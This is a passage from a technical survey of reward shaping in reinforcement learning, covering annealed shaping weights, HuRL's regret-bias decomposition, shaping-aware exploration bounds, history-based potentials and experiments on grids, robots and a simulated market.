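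A floor on β is riskier if the shaping contains a fault. In the faulty version of the task with two endings, the worse ending, B, has the higher shaped return only while β is above 0.4, so a floor of 0.1 does no harm. If B's terminal potential were 3 instead of 0.5, its shaped return at the floor would be 1.1, against 1.0 for A. The agent would then train towards the wrong ending until the last step. A schedule that went to zero would have removed the fault.

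The same test applies to bonuses that are not potential-based. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, with the bonus multiplied by a weight β, moving forward and back gives a total reward of 3β − 2, so the agent gains from this only while β is above 2/3. A floor of 0.1 on the weight would be low enough there, but a designer who doesn't know the threshold can't be sure that any positive floor is safe.

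### What remains when the weight reaches zero

If a bonus can change the best policy, reducing β to 0 restores the original objective, unless rewards shaped earlier in training remain in a replay buffer. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that relies on this by shrinking the shaping reward so that policy invariance holds by the end of training. Correct potential-based shaping already leaves the best policy unchanged, so reducing β to 0 only removes the offset from the correct values.

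The policy's parameters don't change at the moment β reaches zero, so an agent that has learned to turn into the side room still does so in the next episode. Only further updates can change this, and the buffer gets no new data from states the agent has stopped visiting.

Experiments with the two-stage method for robots suggest that a network can carry over much of what it learned under one reward to the next. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, from 2024, tested resetting either the network weights or the replay buffer when the reward changed. The weights learned in the first stage accounted for most of the method's success, while resetting the buffer made little difference. Freitag and colleagues later concluded that reusing the moves stored in the buffer was critical for stable training, so the evidence on the buffer is mixed. The inherited behaviour was useful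 in these experiments because the first stage had taught the task itself, but an agent could carry over a bad habit in the same way.

Lost exploration is often the hardest part to recover. Many programs reduce random exploration over the same period as β. Suppose ε falls linearly from 0.1 to 0 over 10,000 episodes, and the agent has two actions. It tries the less favoured action about 250 times in total, but only two or three times in the last 1,000 episodes. An agent that starts those last 1,000 episodes with an estimate of −0.8 for an action worth 1.2 would need about 22 tries of that action to raise the estimate above 1.0, the value of the other action.

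Exploration therefore needs to continue after shaping ends. If ε stays at 0.1 after β reaches zero, the agent in this example needs about 440 more episodes to correct its choice. If the simulator is slow, the designer has to reserve those episodes before training starts by scheduling shaping to end earlier.

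## Proofs about removing guidance under a limited data budget

Ending guidance early leaves more episodes for correcting mistakes but fewer in which the agent has help. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) expresses a similar trade-off as an exact equation. Its method, HuRL, starts from the same sort of guess about states as potential-based shaping but uses it differently, so the equation applies only indirectly to annealing β.

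### Shortening the horizon

HuRL takes a heuristic h, which is a guess at the optimal value of each state, and trains the learner on an altered problem. The reward for a move from s to s′ becomes

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′),

and the discount factor drops from γ to λγ. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and the method raises it towards 1 during training. It is a mixing coefficient and has nothing to do with the λ of generalized advantage estimation, although a program can use both.

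At λ = 1 the altered problem is the original task. At λ = 0 the learner scores each action by its immediate reward plus γh(s′) and looks no further ahead. At values in between, the learner gets part of its information about the future from the heuristic and the rest from experience.

The method saves data by shortening the horizon. An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Multiplying γ by λ = 0.95 shortens the horizon to about 17 steps. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon.

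Multiplying a shaping term by β leaves the horizon unchanged. HuRL, by contrast, has the same optimal policies as a problem that adds the full shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) and gives the learner a lower discount factor, λγ. The discount factors in the shaping term and the learner then differ, which is a fault in ordinary shaping, but HuRL introduces the mismatch on purpose and accepts some bias to shorten the horizon. Raising λ to 1 therefore restores an objective that HuRL had changed, whereas lowering β in correct potential-based shaping has no such change to undo.

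The corridor with the side room D shows the bias. Let h be the designer's guesses, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0. At B, stepping to C scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and entering D scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent enters D, comes back through the only door and enters D again, forever. Under potential-based shaping, the −0.45 for leaving D would eventually correct this. HuRL at λ = 0 has no such correction, and more data doesn't change the choice. Stepping to C becomes the better move in the altered problem once λ exceeds about 0.16.

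### Regret and bias

Theorem 4.1 in the HuRL paper splits the gap between the optimal policy and any policy π into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias.

Write Ṽ* and Q̃* for the optimal state and action values of the altered problem. The regret is the expected sum of

γ^t [Ṽ*(s_t) − Q̃*(s_t, a_t)]

over all steps t, which adds up how much worse each chosen action is than the best one in the altered problem. It is zero once the learner has solved that problem. The bias is

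V*(s₀) − Ṽ*(s₀) + (1 − λ) × the expected sum of γ^(t+1) [h(s_{t+1}) − Ṽ*(s_{t+1})].

The bias is the loss from solving the altered problem instead of the task. It is zero at λ = 1, where the two problems coincide.

The next table applies the split to an agent that starts at A and then alternates between B and D forever. The agent never earns the reward at G, so it falls short of the optimum by 0.81 whatever λ is.

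| λ | Regret | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

At λ = 0 the agent has already solved the altered problem, so more training can't help. At λ = 0.5 most of the shortfall is regret. Once the agent solves the altered problem for λ = 0.5, it walks straight to G. The bias then disappears too, because it depends on which states the policy visits.

A small λ makes the altered problem easier, so the learner can reduce its regret quickly on a limited budget, but the bias may stay large. A λ close to 1 keeps the problem faithful to the task but leaves the learner more to discover. This trade-off between exploration and fidelity differs from the one in annealed potential-based shaping, where the bias in this sense is zero at every β and the losses come from incomplete learning.

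The equation holds for any policy, including one computed by a neural network. It doesn't estimate how much data a network needs to reduce the regret. That amount depends on the learning algorithm. The analysis also treats λ as fixed. It explains why someone might raise λ over time, but it doesn't determine where λ should start, how fast it should rise or what shape the schedule should have.

### How good the heuristic has to be

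If h equals the optimal value function, the bias is zero at every λ. If h is off by at most ε in any state, the proof bounds the bias by

(2x + x²)ε, where x = (1 − λ)γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100. If ε = 1, the bound on the bias is about 34 at λ = 0.95, about 3 at λ = 0.99 and about 0.2 at λ = 0.999. The real bias can be far smaller than these worst-case values.

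Adding the same constant to h everywhere changes neither the regret nor the bias. The sizes of the differences in h between states still matter, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the ordering of the states does. Raising h(D) from 0.9 to 3 leaves the order of the corridor's states unchanged, but at λ = 0.5 it makes entering D the better move. The constant must also apply to terminal states. If the designer adds 1 to h at A, B, C and D but leaves h(G) at zero, then at λ = 0 stepping left from C scores 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, while finishing scores only 1.

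Overestimates are the more dangerous error in HuRL. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic h improvable if every state s has an action whose immediate reward plus the discounted heuristic value of the next state is at least h(s). They proved that an improvable heuristic never exceeds the optimal value of the altered problem, which removes one of the two sources of bias in their bound. The designer's guess fails this test at D, because the only move from there leads to B and gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than h(D) = 0.9.

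For a tabular Q-learner, overestimates were easier to correct than underestimates. The advice is different here because the heuristic h is part of the reward, and visiting D can correct a value estimate but not h. Cheng and colleagues also proved that some methods for learning from stored data produce improvable heuristics, because these methods are designed to estimate low where data is scarce.

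They illustrated the trade-off with a chain of ten states. The agent starts at state 3 and moves left or right, and both ends are absorbing. There is a reward of 0.1 nearby on the left, while the route to the right begins with a penalty of 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to go right. With λ = 0.5 and a heuristic of zero, the agent looks less than two steps ahead, so the penalty deters it from going right.

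The researchers then tried two other heuristics, the value function of this short-sighted policy and that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the chain in the same way as the optimal ones. With the random policy's values as h, HuRL reached the optimal return at λ = 0.5 or less. With the short-sighted policy's values, it found the best policy only as λ approached 1. So a designer can't judge a heuristic by the performance of the policy it came from.

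### Robot and game experiments from 2021

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains neural networks from a replay buffer. In the Reacher task, a robot arm received a reward of −1 per step until its tip was within 0.01 of a target. The heuristic was the reward minus 100 times the distance to the target.

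The other four tasks had frequent rewards, and their heuristics came from data. The researchers saved 50 policies from earlier SAC runs, used them to collect about 500,000 moves, and trained a network to predict the returns. They also started the agents from a policy that imitated the data.

The comparison included plain SAC, SAC with the imitation start, HuRL with a heuristic of zero, and SAC with ordinary potential-based shaping, each run with 30 random seeds. On Reacher, SAC struggled with and without shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. HuRL also learned faster on the other tasks, although the gain was minor on HalfCheetah and the agent may have converged to a worse solution on Swimmer. HuRL with a heuristic of zero did no better than SAC with the imitation start.

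Ordinary shaping made SAC worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues say this is because shaping changes the scale of the values, to which SAC is sensitive, and doesn't shorten the horizon. Their proof that HuRL keeps values in their original range requires the heuristic to lie in that range too, but on Reacher it often doesn't. With γ = 0.9, no discounted return there can be below −10, but the heuristic is below −10 whenever the arm is more than 0.09 from the target. The shorter horizon is therefore the better explanation on that task.

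The comparison provides little evidence about annealed shaping because none of the baselines reduced a shaping weight. The researchers also tuned HuRL's λ for each task but report no such tuning for the weight of the shaping term.

HuRL's schedule raises λ from λ₀ along a tanh curve, which climbs quickly and then levels off. In the version that reaches 1 at the end of training, λ completes about 88% of its rise in the first half. The tuning options also included a curve so slow that λ barely moved and one that jumped almost immediately to 1. The table shows the selected settings, with horizons computed as 1/(1 − discount factor). The last row is a separate experiment on Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with program-generated levels.

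| Task | λ₀ | Horizon of the task | Horizon at the start | Selected schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | Nearly constant |
| Hopper | 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | Nearly constant |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 100 | 50 | Nearly constant |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | Reaches 1 at the end |
| Humanoid | 0.9 | 100 | 9 | Reaches 1 at the end |
| Procgen | 0.99 | 100 | 50 | Reaches 1 about halfway |

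In three of the five robot tasks, the tuned agent never trained on the true objective. It still scored better than plain SAC on those tasks, so with a limited budget a permanent bias can do less harm than the extra regret of a long horizon. A follow-up test on Hopper supports this. The researchers held λ constant at several values, and performance dropped when λ was above 0.98. The worst-case bound on the bias is valid but would not have helped in choosing λ, because for Hopper's tuned setting it is about 2,600 times the error in the heuristic.

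On Procgen, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with one λ schedule for all 16 games and ran each game 20 times. They fixed the separate λ in generalized advantage estimation at 0.95. HuRL did better than plain PPO in half of the games and matched it in most of the rest.

They built each game's heuristic by first training policies for eight million steps, as long as the run that the heuristic later sped up. So the experiment measures the benefit of a heuristic that already exists. If someone has to produce the heuristic with the same slow simulator, the steps this takes should count toward the data budget.

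### When a guess reduces the search

Another kind of proof is about how much data a good guess saves. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) modifies an algorithm called UCBVI. This is a different group from the one behind *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. UCBVI keeps a table of how often each action led to each next state. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions so that its value estimates stay at or above the true optimal values with high probability, and then plans with those estimates.

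The modified version, UCBVI-Shaped, is given a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value V*(s) of each state. The guess must satisfy V*(s) ≤ cṼ(s) for some factor c. (Gupta and colleagues call this factor β, but it isn't a shaping weight.) The algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the guess instead of by the episode length, and it caps its value estimates at cṼ(s). It adds no potential-based term to the reward.

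The cut-off lets the algorithm stop exploring whole regions. Suppose a left-hand door leads to 1,000 rooms whose guessed values are all 0.3, and a right-hand door leads to a state worth 1. If c = 1.5, nothing behind the left-hand door can be worth more than 0.45. After enough tries to measure where the door leads, the agent can ignore it without visiting all the rooms. If c = 4, the upper limit is 1.2, which is too loose to rule the rooms out. A smaller gap between the upper limit and the value of the better choice takes more tries to detect, and the bound on that number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

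Gupta and colleagues measure regret as the total shortfall over T training episodes, unlike the regret in HuRL, which describes a single policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term of their bound is

H × c × Ṽ_max × √(S_left × A × T),

where H is the episode length, Ṽ_max is the largest guessed value, A is the number of actions and S_left is the number of states that the guess can't rule out. The standard bound contains the full number of states instead, and H² in place of H × c × Ṽ_max. If the guess rules out 90% of the states, then by this term the agent needs a tenth as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall. The remaining terms grow only with the logarithm of T, though they can be large when the gaps are small.

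They tested the algorithm in small mazes with a single reward at the goal. They made each guess by distorting the true optimal value of each state by a random factor, so the tests check the mechanism, not whether a designer could produce such a guess. UCBVI-Shaped learned faster than UCBVI. The improvement was largest in a maze where the agent started in the middle of a double corridor and one whole side was irrelevant. It was smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Factors of 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, while very large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal.

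If a designer doesn't know c, an additional procedure can choose among candidate values during training. In the mazes, this procedure did about as well as knowing c in advance, except when c was large.

The proof covers tabular problems with a finite number of states and actions, and it doesn't extend to neural networks. It also doesn't support reducing β on a linear or cosine schedule. In the proof, the bonus for each action shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it, so guidance fades at different speeds in different states. An annealed β falls at the same speed everywhere, including in states the agent has hardly visited.

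### Potentials based on what the learner has seen

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) lets the potential depend on the agent's history by defining it on the states of a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Each of these states contains the agent's position and its entire history of states, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is a policy in a BAMDP, because it maps everything seen so far to a next action. The best such policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given the range of tasks the agent might face.

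The value of a state in this model consists of the value of the agent's position before it has learned anything and the extra return made possible by the information it has gathered. An ordinary potential can express only the first part, but a potential φ that depends on the history can also reward the agent for gathering information.

Lidayan and colleagues proved that a shaping term of the form γφ(new history) − φ(old history) leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this for every problem. An annealed potential fits this form if the program multiplies each state's potential by the weight for that state's time step, as in time-indexed shaping. The weight may depend on the learner's past scores, because the history contains them. The result concerns the return over the agent's whole period of learning, and it gives no reason to prefer one schedule over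 another. It applies directly to meta-learning, in which one program trains another to be a good learner.

They demonstrated this with a game in which an agent chooses between two levers ten times. One lever pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid first. Shaping with this potential helped a recurrent network learn the best strategy sooner. When the researchers used the same count directly as a reward, the network learned to keep pulling the first lever that paid, even when it was the worse one. If the agent picks levers at random until one pays, the first to pay is the worse lever 10% of the time.

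A related bound covers an algorithm that plans only k steps ahead. Truncating the plan leaves an uncancelled potential at the end, which adds at most 2γ^k φ_max to the loss, where φ_max is the largest absolute potential. With γ = 0.99 and φ_max = 10, this term is 7.3 for k = 100 and 0.13 for k = 500. It is proportional to the shaping weight.

Lidayan and colleagues proved a more limited result for an ordinary learner. It requires a potential that is bounded and never falls during training, such as a count of the different states visited so far. Then for any tolerance ε, there is a training step after which any policy the learner produces that maximises the shaped return has a task return within ε of the best possible.

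After the intermediate shaping terms cancel in an episode of N steps, only the final potential, multiplied by γ^N, can favour one policy over another, and only if it can still increase. A bounded quantity that never decreases must converge, so the possible advantage eventually falls below ε.

The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the program has to give the remaining shaping rewards on the last step.

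The theorem guarantees its result only "eventually" and gives no rate, which matters when data is limited. In one experiment, the agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and the potential was the number of different levers tried. This potential can rise at most 100 times, but it stops rising only once the agent has tried every lever. An agent that normally repeats one lever and picks at random on a tenth of its pulls needs about 5,200 pulls on average to try them all. If training stops after 1,000 pulls, the guarantee may not yet apply.

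The theorem applies to a neural network only if it finds a policy that maximises the shaped return. In the experiment, a deep Q-network learned to pull the right lever every time. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, it kept switching between the right lever and others.

Annealing an ordinary potential doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because β_tΦ(s_t) rises and falls as the agent moves between states. A potential that records progress needs no annealing schedule, because its rewards end once the agent stops finding anything new.

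Lidayan and colleagues compared the two kinds of potential in Mountain Car, where a car must roll back and forth in a valley to gather enough speed to climb out. The reward is −1 per step for up to 200 steps. When they added a bonus directly to the reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When they used that distance as an ordinary potential, the agent had no incentive to avoid the goal, but it learned no faster than without shaping. They suggest that the penalty for rolling back cancelled the bonus too soon. When they used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, rolling back carried no penalty, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

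## Experiments with a potential held fixed

If an experiment never changes the potential or its weight, a schedule can't be responsible for the result. Müller and Kudenko ran several such experiments to learn why the same potential can speed up one learner and stall another. They found that the effect depends on the learner's starting estimates and the task's ordinary reward, and that adding a constant to the potential can correct for both.

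### What the first update does

Suppose all of a Q-learner's estimates start at the same value, Q_init. The first time the agent makes a move, its target is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ_init. The estimate for that move rises if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init.

A greedy agent repeats an action whose estimate has risen and abandons one whose estimate has fallen. Müller and Kudenko therefore want an action's estimate to rise if and only if the action moves the agent to a higher potential.

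A move that ends the episode has no next estimate, so the condition becomes r − Φ(s) > Q_init. The paper keeps the factor 1 − γ here too, which makes no difference when Q_init is zero. With estimates that start at zero, a goal with reward 1 looks attractive on the first visit only if the state before it has a potential below 1, so scaling up a good potential can make the goal look bad.

The next table shows this in the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and estimates that start at zero. Each number is the target when the agent first tries a move. All three potentials rank the states correctly.

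| Potentials of A, B, C | Bump into the wall at A | A to B | C back to B | C to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | −0.025 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.25 |

Only the last potential gives every useful move a positive target and every useless move a negative one. The first rewards the agent for bumping into the wall, and the second makes finishing look worse than turning back.

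### Paid to wait

An agent that bumps into the wall stays in the same state s, so its shaping reward is γΦ(s) − Φ(s), or −(1 − γ)Φ(s). Because the discount γ is slightly below 1, this is a small penalty if the potential is positive and a small reward if it is negative. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −50, the agent receives 0.5 for every step it stays in place.

Waiting doesn't increase the complete return. If the agent moves straight from that state to an ending with zero potential, it receives 50 in shaping reward. If it waits k steps first, it receives 50(1 − γ^k) while waiting and then 50γ^k for the move, for the same total of 50. A short-sighted learner counts the reward for waiting but not the fall in the later reward. It may still choose to move on if it has tried that too, because progress usually gives more reward than waiting. The risk that it keeps waiting is greatest when it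 tries waiting first.

The same effect gives small moves the wrong sign. With a negative potential, the agent also earns a reward for slipping back by less than (1 − γ)|Φ(s)|/γ. With a positive potential, it pays a penalty for any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. On a 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1, each correct step raises the potential by about 0.021. Once the potential exceeds about 0.4, every correct step earns a negative shaping reward. (Müller and Kudenko place this problem at low positive potentials, but their own inequality puts it at high ones.)

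Their remedy is a potential that grows exponentially, so each correct step raises it by the same percentage. They used a base of 32, which makes the increase about 7% on this grid. That is more than the 5% lost to discounting, so correct steps earn a positive reward everywhere.

### Adding a constant to the potential

An exponential potential doesn't help if the task's ordinary reward or the starting estimates move the threshold away from zero. Let r₀ be the task reward for every move except the one into the goal. Müller and Kudenko add a constant to every non-terminal potential:

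Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1).

Adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential changes the shaping reward on a move between two non-terminal states by γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b. They set b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r₀, which cancels r₀ and Q_init in the first update, so that update raises the estimate whenever γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive.

Wiewiora's equivalence gives a simple reading of this choice. An unshaped learner that makes the same updates would start from Q_init + Φ_b(s), which works out as

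Φ(s) + r₀/(1 − γ).

The second term is the return of an agent that never reaches the goal. The shift therefore makes the learner start as if its initial values were this return plus the potential, whatever values its table actually held.

The terminal potential has to stay at zero, so the shift changes the reward for a move that ends the episode by b/(1 − γ) instead of b. If the ordinary reward is −1 and γ = 0.95, the shift lowers the other potentials by about 20 and adds about 20 to the reward for any ending. The complete return still changes by the same amount on every route, but early in training a bad ending can look as good as the goal.

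### The grid experiments

Müller and Kudenko first gave a tabular Q-learner the optimal values as its potential, on a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Even with this perfect potential, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps when its estimates started at −1 or 1. When they started at 1, the agent had to try every action, possibly several times, before its estimates came down. When they started at −1, it tended to repeat whichever poor action it had tried first. With initial estimates of zero, it learned quickly but took a long time to become stable. A slightly pessimistic start, 0.01 away from zero, fixed this.

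The main grid experiment used the distance to the goal as the potential, rescaled and made exponential as described above. Each agent had a learning rate of 0.1, a 5% chance of a random action and 250 steps per episode. Müller and Kudenko trained five agents for each combination of starting estimate (−1, 0 or 1) and value of b.

When the only reward was 1 at the goal, just one value of the constant b worked for each starting estimate, the one the formula predicts. Depending on the estimate, that value raises the potential by 1, leaves it unchanged or lowers it by 1. With the wrong constant, the agents did not improve in 250,000 steps, even though the potential ranked every state correctly.

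When each step gave a reward of −1, the predicted constants were again the best, but the five agents differed widely. Some learned very quickly, and others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. The program set the potential to zero at these cutoffs, so agents received the extra reward of about 20 when they ran out of time. If the cutoff exists only to restart the walk, the remedy described earlier for interrupted episodes would prevent this.

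The grid results are stronger evidence for the formula than for pessimistic starting values in general, because there was only one goal and the potential was a perfect guide to it. With a misleading potential, the same low starting values would leave good states unvisited where the potential was too low.

### Cart Pole and Mountain Car

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning from a replay buffer, and set γ = 0.99. They trained ten agents for each setting and measured the length of separate evaluation episodes, which reflects success at the task itself in both environments.

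In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step until it fails. The potential was higher when the pole was closer to vertical, but it did not account for the requirement that the cart stay on its track. The formula implies that b should be about −1. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped agents and reached better policies, while agents with a positive b scored close to zero throughout.

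A positive b is harmful here because it rewards failure. With b = 1, dropping the pole would earn about 100 immediately, while each step of balancing would earn about 2. Balancing for long enough is still worth more, as the theorem requires, but the agent has to learn to look far ahead to discover this.

In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. This is an imperfect guide, since the car must slow down whenever it changes direction. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and those with b = 1, the predicted value, learned the best policies. Some agents on the grid had got stuck at cutoffs, but the DQN agents with a good b varied little between runs.

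These experiments don't test how closely the constant has to match in a neural network. The untrained networks' estimates mostly lay between −1 and 1, and updates at other states could change a state's estimate before the agent reached it. Müller and Kudenko therefore corrected only for the task reward, which matters far more at γ = 0.99.

### A humanoid robot and a hundredfold range of weights

An earlier experiment varied the weight of the shaping term instead of its constant. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon and three colleagues at MIT used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. They encoded each of three posture goals (an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs) either as a direct bonus, paid on every step, or as a potential. They scored all agents on the unshaped reward, which combined speed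 tracking with penalties for faults such as high torque and falling.

With tuned weights, the potential-based agents learned only slightly faster than the others and scored slightly higher. They differed more clearly in consistency, with a variance across ten runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct bonuses and 2.03 for no shaping.

The researchers then added one posture term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed far less when the term was added as a potential than when it was added as a direct bonus. At high weights, the direct bonuses made the robot satisfy the posture term at the expense of running. The bonus for an upright torso hurt performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

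The two ranges differed in absolute terms. The tuned weight for an upright torso was 5 as a direct bonus and 1 as a potential, so the largest weights were 50 and 10. The rewards differed by much more than these weights suggest, because the potential rewarded the torso only for becoming more upright, while the direct bonus at its largest weight gave 50 for every step spent upright, compared with 10 for perfect speed tracking.

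Jeon and colleagues also left the discount out of the shaping term, because training was unstable with it. The robot chose an action 100 times a second, so its posture changed little between steps and the term −(1 − γ)Φ(s) could easily outweigh a real improvement. Leaving out the discount breaks policy invariance, but the leftover reward for an upright torso was at most 0.1 per step, even at the largest weight. The change probably did less harm than the instability it removed, but it means the experiment is not a strict test of the theorem.

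The choice of learner may also explain the tolerance for different weights. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) avoids PPO on the grounds that its multi-step returns cancel the intermediate shaping terms. With λ = 0.95, as in the humanoid experiment, the cancellation is only partial while the critic is inaccurate, but it should still make PPO less sensitive to the weight than a learner that uses one-step returns.

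A newer experiment with SAC, which does learn from one-step targets, found more sensitivity to the weight. In *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026), as the weight of an energy term increased, performance rose to a single peak and then fell in all four test environments, with five runs in each. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the method's reward also includes a penalty on the agent's actions, which can change the best policy.

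### An exact potential in a noisy market

In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) tested shaping with the best possible potential. Their PPO agent plays a broker who takes clients' orders and chooses how fast to trade in the market. This game has a known mathematical solution, so they could use the exact optimal value function as the potential. They used no discounting and set the terminal potential to zero.

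With an exact potential, the average next reward already reflects how good an action was, and here that average falls with the square of the action's distance from the best one. Wong and Campajola trained five pairs of agents, one shaped and one unshaped, with the same initial weights and market paths within each pair. They chose each agent's checkpoint with the best task payoff and tested it on 250 new paths.

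Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of the five pairs. Agents of the same design without shaping averaged about −6 or −7, compared with 0.13 for the optimal strategy, so both groups remained far below optimal.

The shaped reward identifies the best action only on average, because random client orders also change the potential from one step to the next. Shaping increased the spread of the rewards by about 75%. An exact potential on the deterministic grid had no such noise. In a separate test, the critics picked the better of two nearby actions only 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, although they could distinguish good states from bad ones.

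Five pairs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, but they show that an exact potential and a correct terminal value don't guarantee a large improvement when training data is limited.

### Demonstrations that lead to the wrong place

Unlike the experiments above, *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) tested potentials that pointed to the wrong goal, using demonstrations on grids of 10, 20 and 30 squares a side. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the goal. The worst demonstrations ended 6 squares from the goal on the two smaller grids and 12 squares from it on the largest.

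The potential was the negative of the agent's distance from the next state in the demonstration. This target moved during an episode, but the potential was still a fixed function of the state because the state included the time step. There was no discounting, which removes the shaping reward for waiting.

The tabular Q-learner reached the optimal task return with every demonstration, including the worst. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent directly for staying close to the demonstration. With this bonus at a weight of 1, the agent still learned the optimal policy, but more slowly. At a weight of 25, the agent moved away from the optimal return because the bonus had changed which policy was best.

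The favourable result can't be attributed to shaping alone, because D-Shape also gives the learner the next demonstration state and replays past moves as if the learner had been aiming for the states it reached. The researchers tested these parts separately only with an optimal demonstration. They also kept the shaping weight β fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how a larger β would affect a learner with a misleading potential.

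### Delay or a lasting wrong policy

The table gives the conditions of four of these experiments.

| Experiment | Learner | Terminal potential | Training budget | Runs per setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Kudenko, main grid | Tabular Q-learning | Zero, also at cutoffs | 250,000 steps | 5 | Steps to the goal |
| Jeon and colleagues | PPO | Not specified | About 98 million steps | 10 in the main comparison | Unshaped reward |
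| Wong and Campajola | PPO | Zero | 4 million steps, or 800 episodes | 5 | Task payoff |
| Wang and colleagues | Tabular Q-learning with replay | Zero | 250,000 steps | 30 | Task return |

The agents in D-Shape recovered from misleading demonstrations, so the potential at most delayed their learning. In the grid experiment with a penalty per step, some agents with the wrong constant began to improve near the end of training, which is weaker evidence that the harm was only a delay.

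The clearest lasting failures come from rewards that the theorem does not cover. Gupta and colleagues put a bonus for choosing the same action as a known policy into the potential-based formula, although the bonus depended on the action as well as the state. In Cart Pole, the agent scored 9 out of 500 with advice from a good policy and 500 with advice from a bad one. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount, which makes the shaping reward negative when the agent keeps following the advice. A more direct explanation is that the formula subtracts the potential of the chosen action from that action's value. It therefore penalises the actions that the advising policy recommends, and more training would not correct this.

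The other failures are harder to classify. The agents with the wrong constant on the goal-reward grid were still far from optimal when training stopped, as were the brokers with and without shaping. A correct terminal potential left the optimal policy unchanged, but that doesn't show whether a particular learner would have found it.

A flat learning curve doesn't show whether an agent would improve with more training either. In the earlier example with an underrated state x, the agent switched to the better option only after about 500 episodes. If training had stopped after 400, its curve would have looked the same as that of an agent that would never switch.

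Comparing shaped returns with task returns, as in the task with two endings, can rule out a faulty objective, but only a longer run with continued exploration can show whether the agent would recover.

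## Experiments that reduce or adapt the weight

Experiments with a changing weight are harder to interpret than those with a fixed one, because researchers have reduced several kinds of guidance. In the experiments below, the weight multiplies advice about actions, a bonus reward or the influence of a teacher, but never an ordinary potential-based term. These kinds of guidance can change which policy is best, so removing them also restores the original objective. Any benefit from reducing the weight may therefore not carry over to correct potential-based shaping.

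### A flaw in turning advice into potentials

A potential assigns values to states, but people often find it easier to give advice about actions, such as "go right or down". In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which converts any such advice into a potential. The designer specifies a reward for following the advice. The learner estimates how much advice reward will follow each action, just as it estimates task values. It uses the negative of this estimate as the potential Φ(s, a), because shaping subtracts the potential from an action's value.

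This potential depends on the action, so it can change how the actions in a state rank. Harutyunyan and colleagues thought that starting Φ at zero would prevent this. Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw in their proof. The shaped value of an action differs from its task value by the current potential, not the initial one:

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

An agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value maximises the task reward plus the advice reward. Suppose γ = 0.3, the agent is one move from a goal with a reward of 1, and the advice gives a reward of 1 for turning back. Finishing immediately is worth 1. Turning back, returning and then finishing is worth 1.09 (0.09 in task reward plus 1 in advice reward), so the agent turns back.

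Behboudian and colleagues tested dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) on a grid of four squares, with γ = 0.3 and advice that always led away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with DPBA did not converge to the best policy, even when the exploration rate started at 0.5 instead of 0.1. The original DPBA experiments did not reveal this problem because they used only helpful advice.

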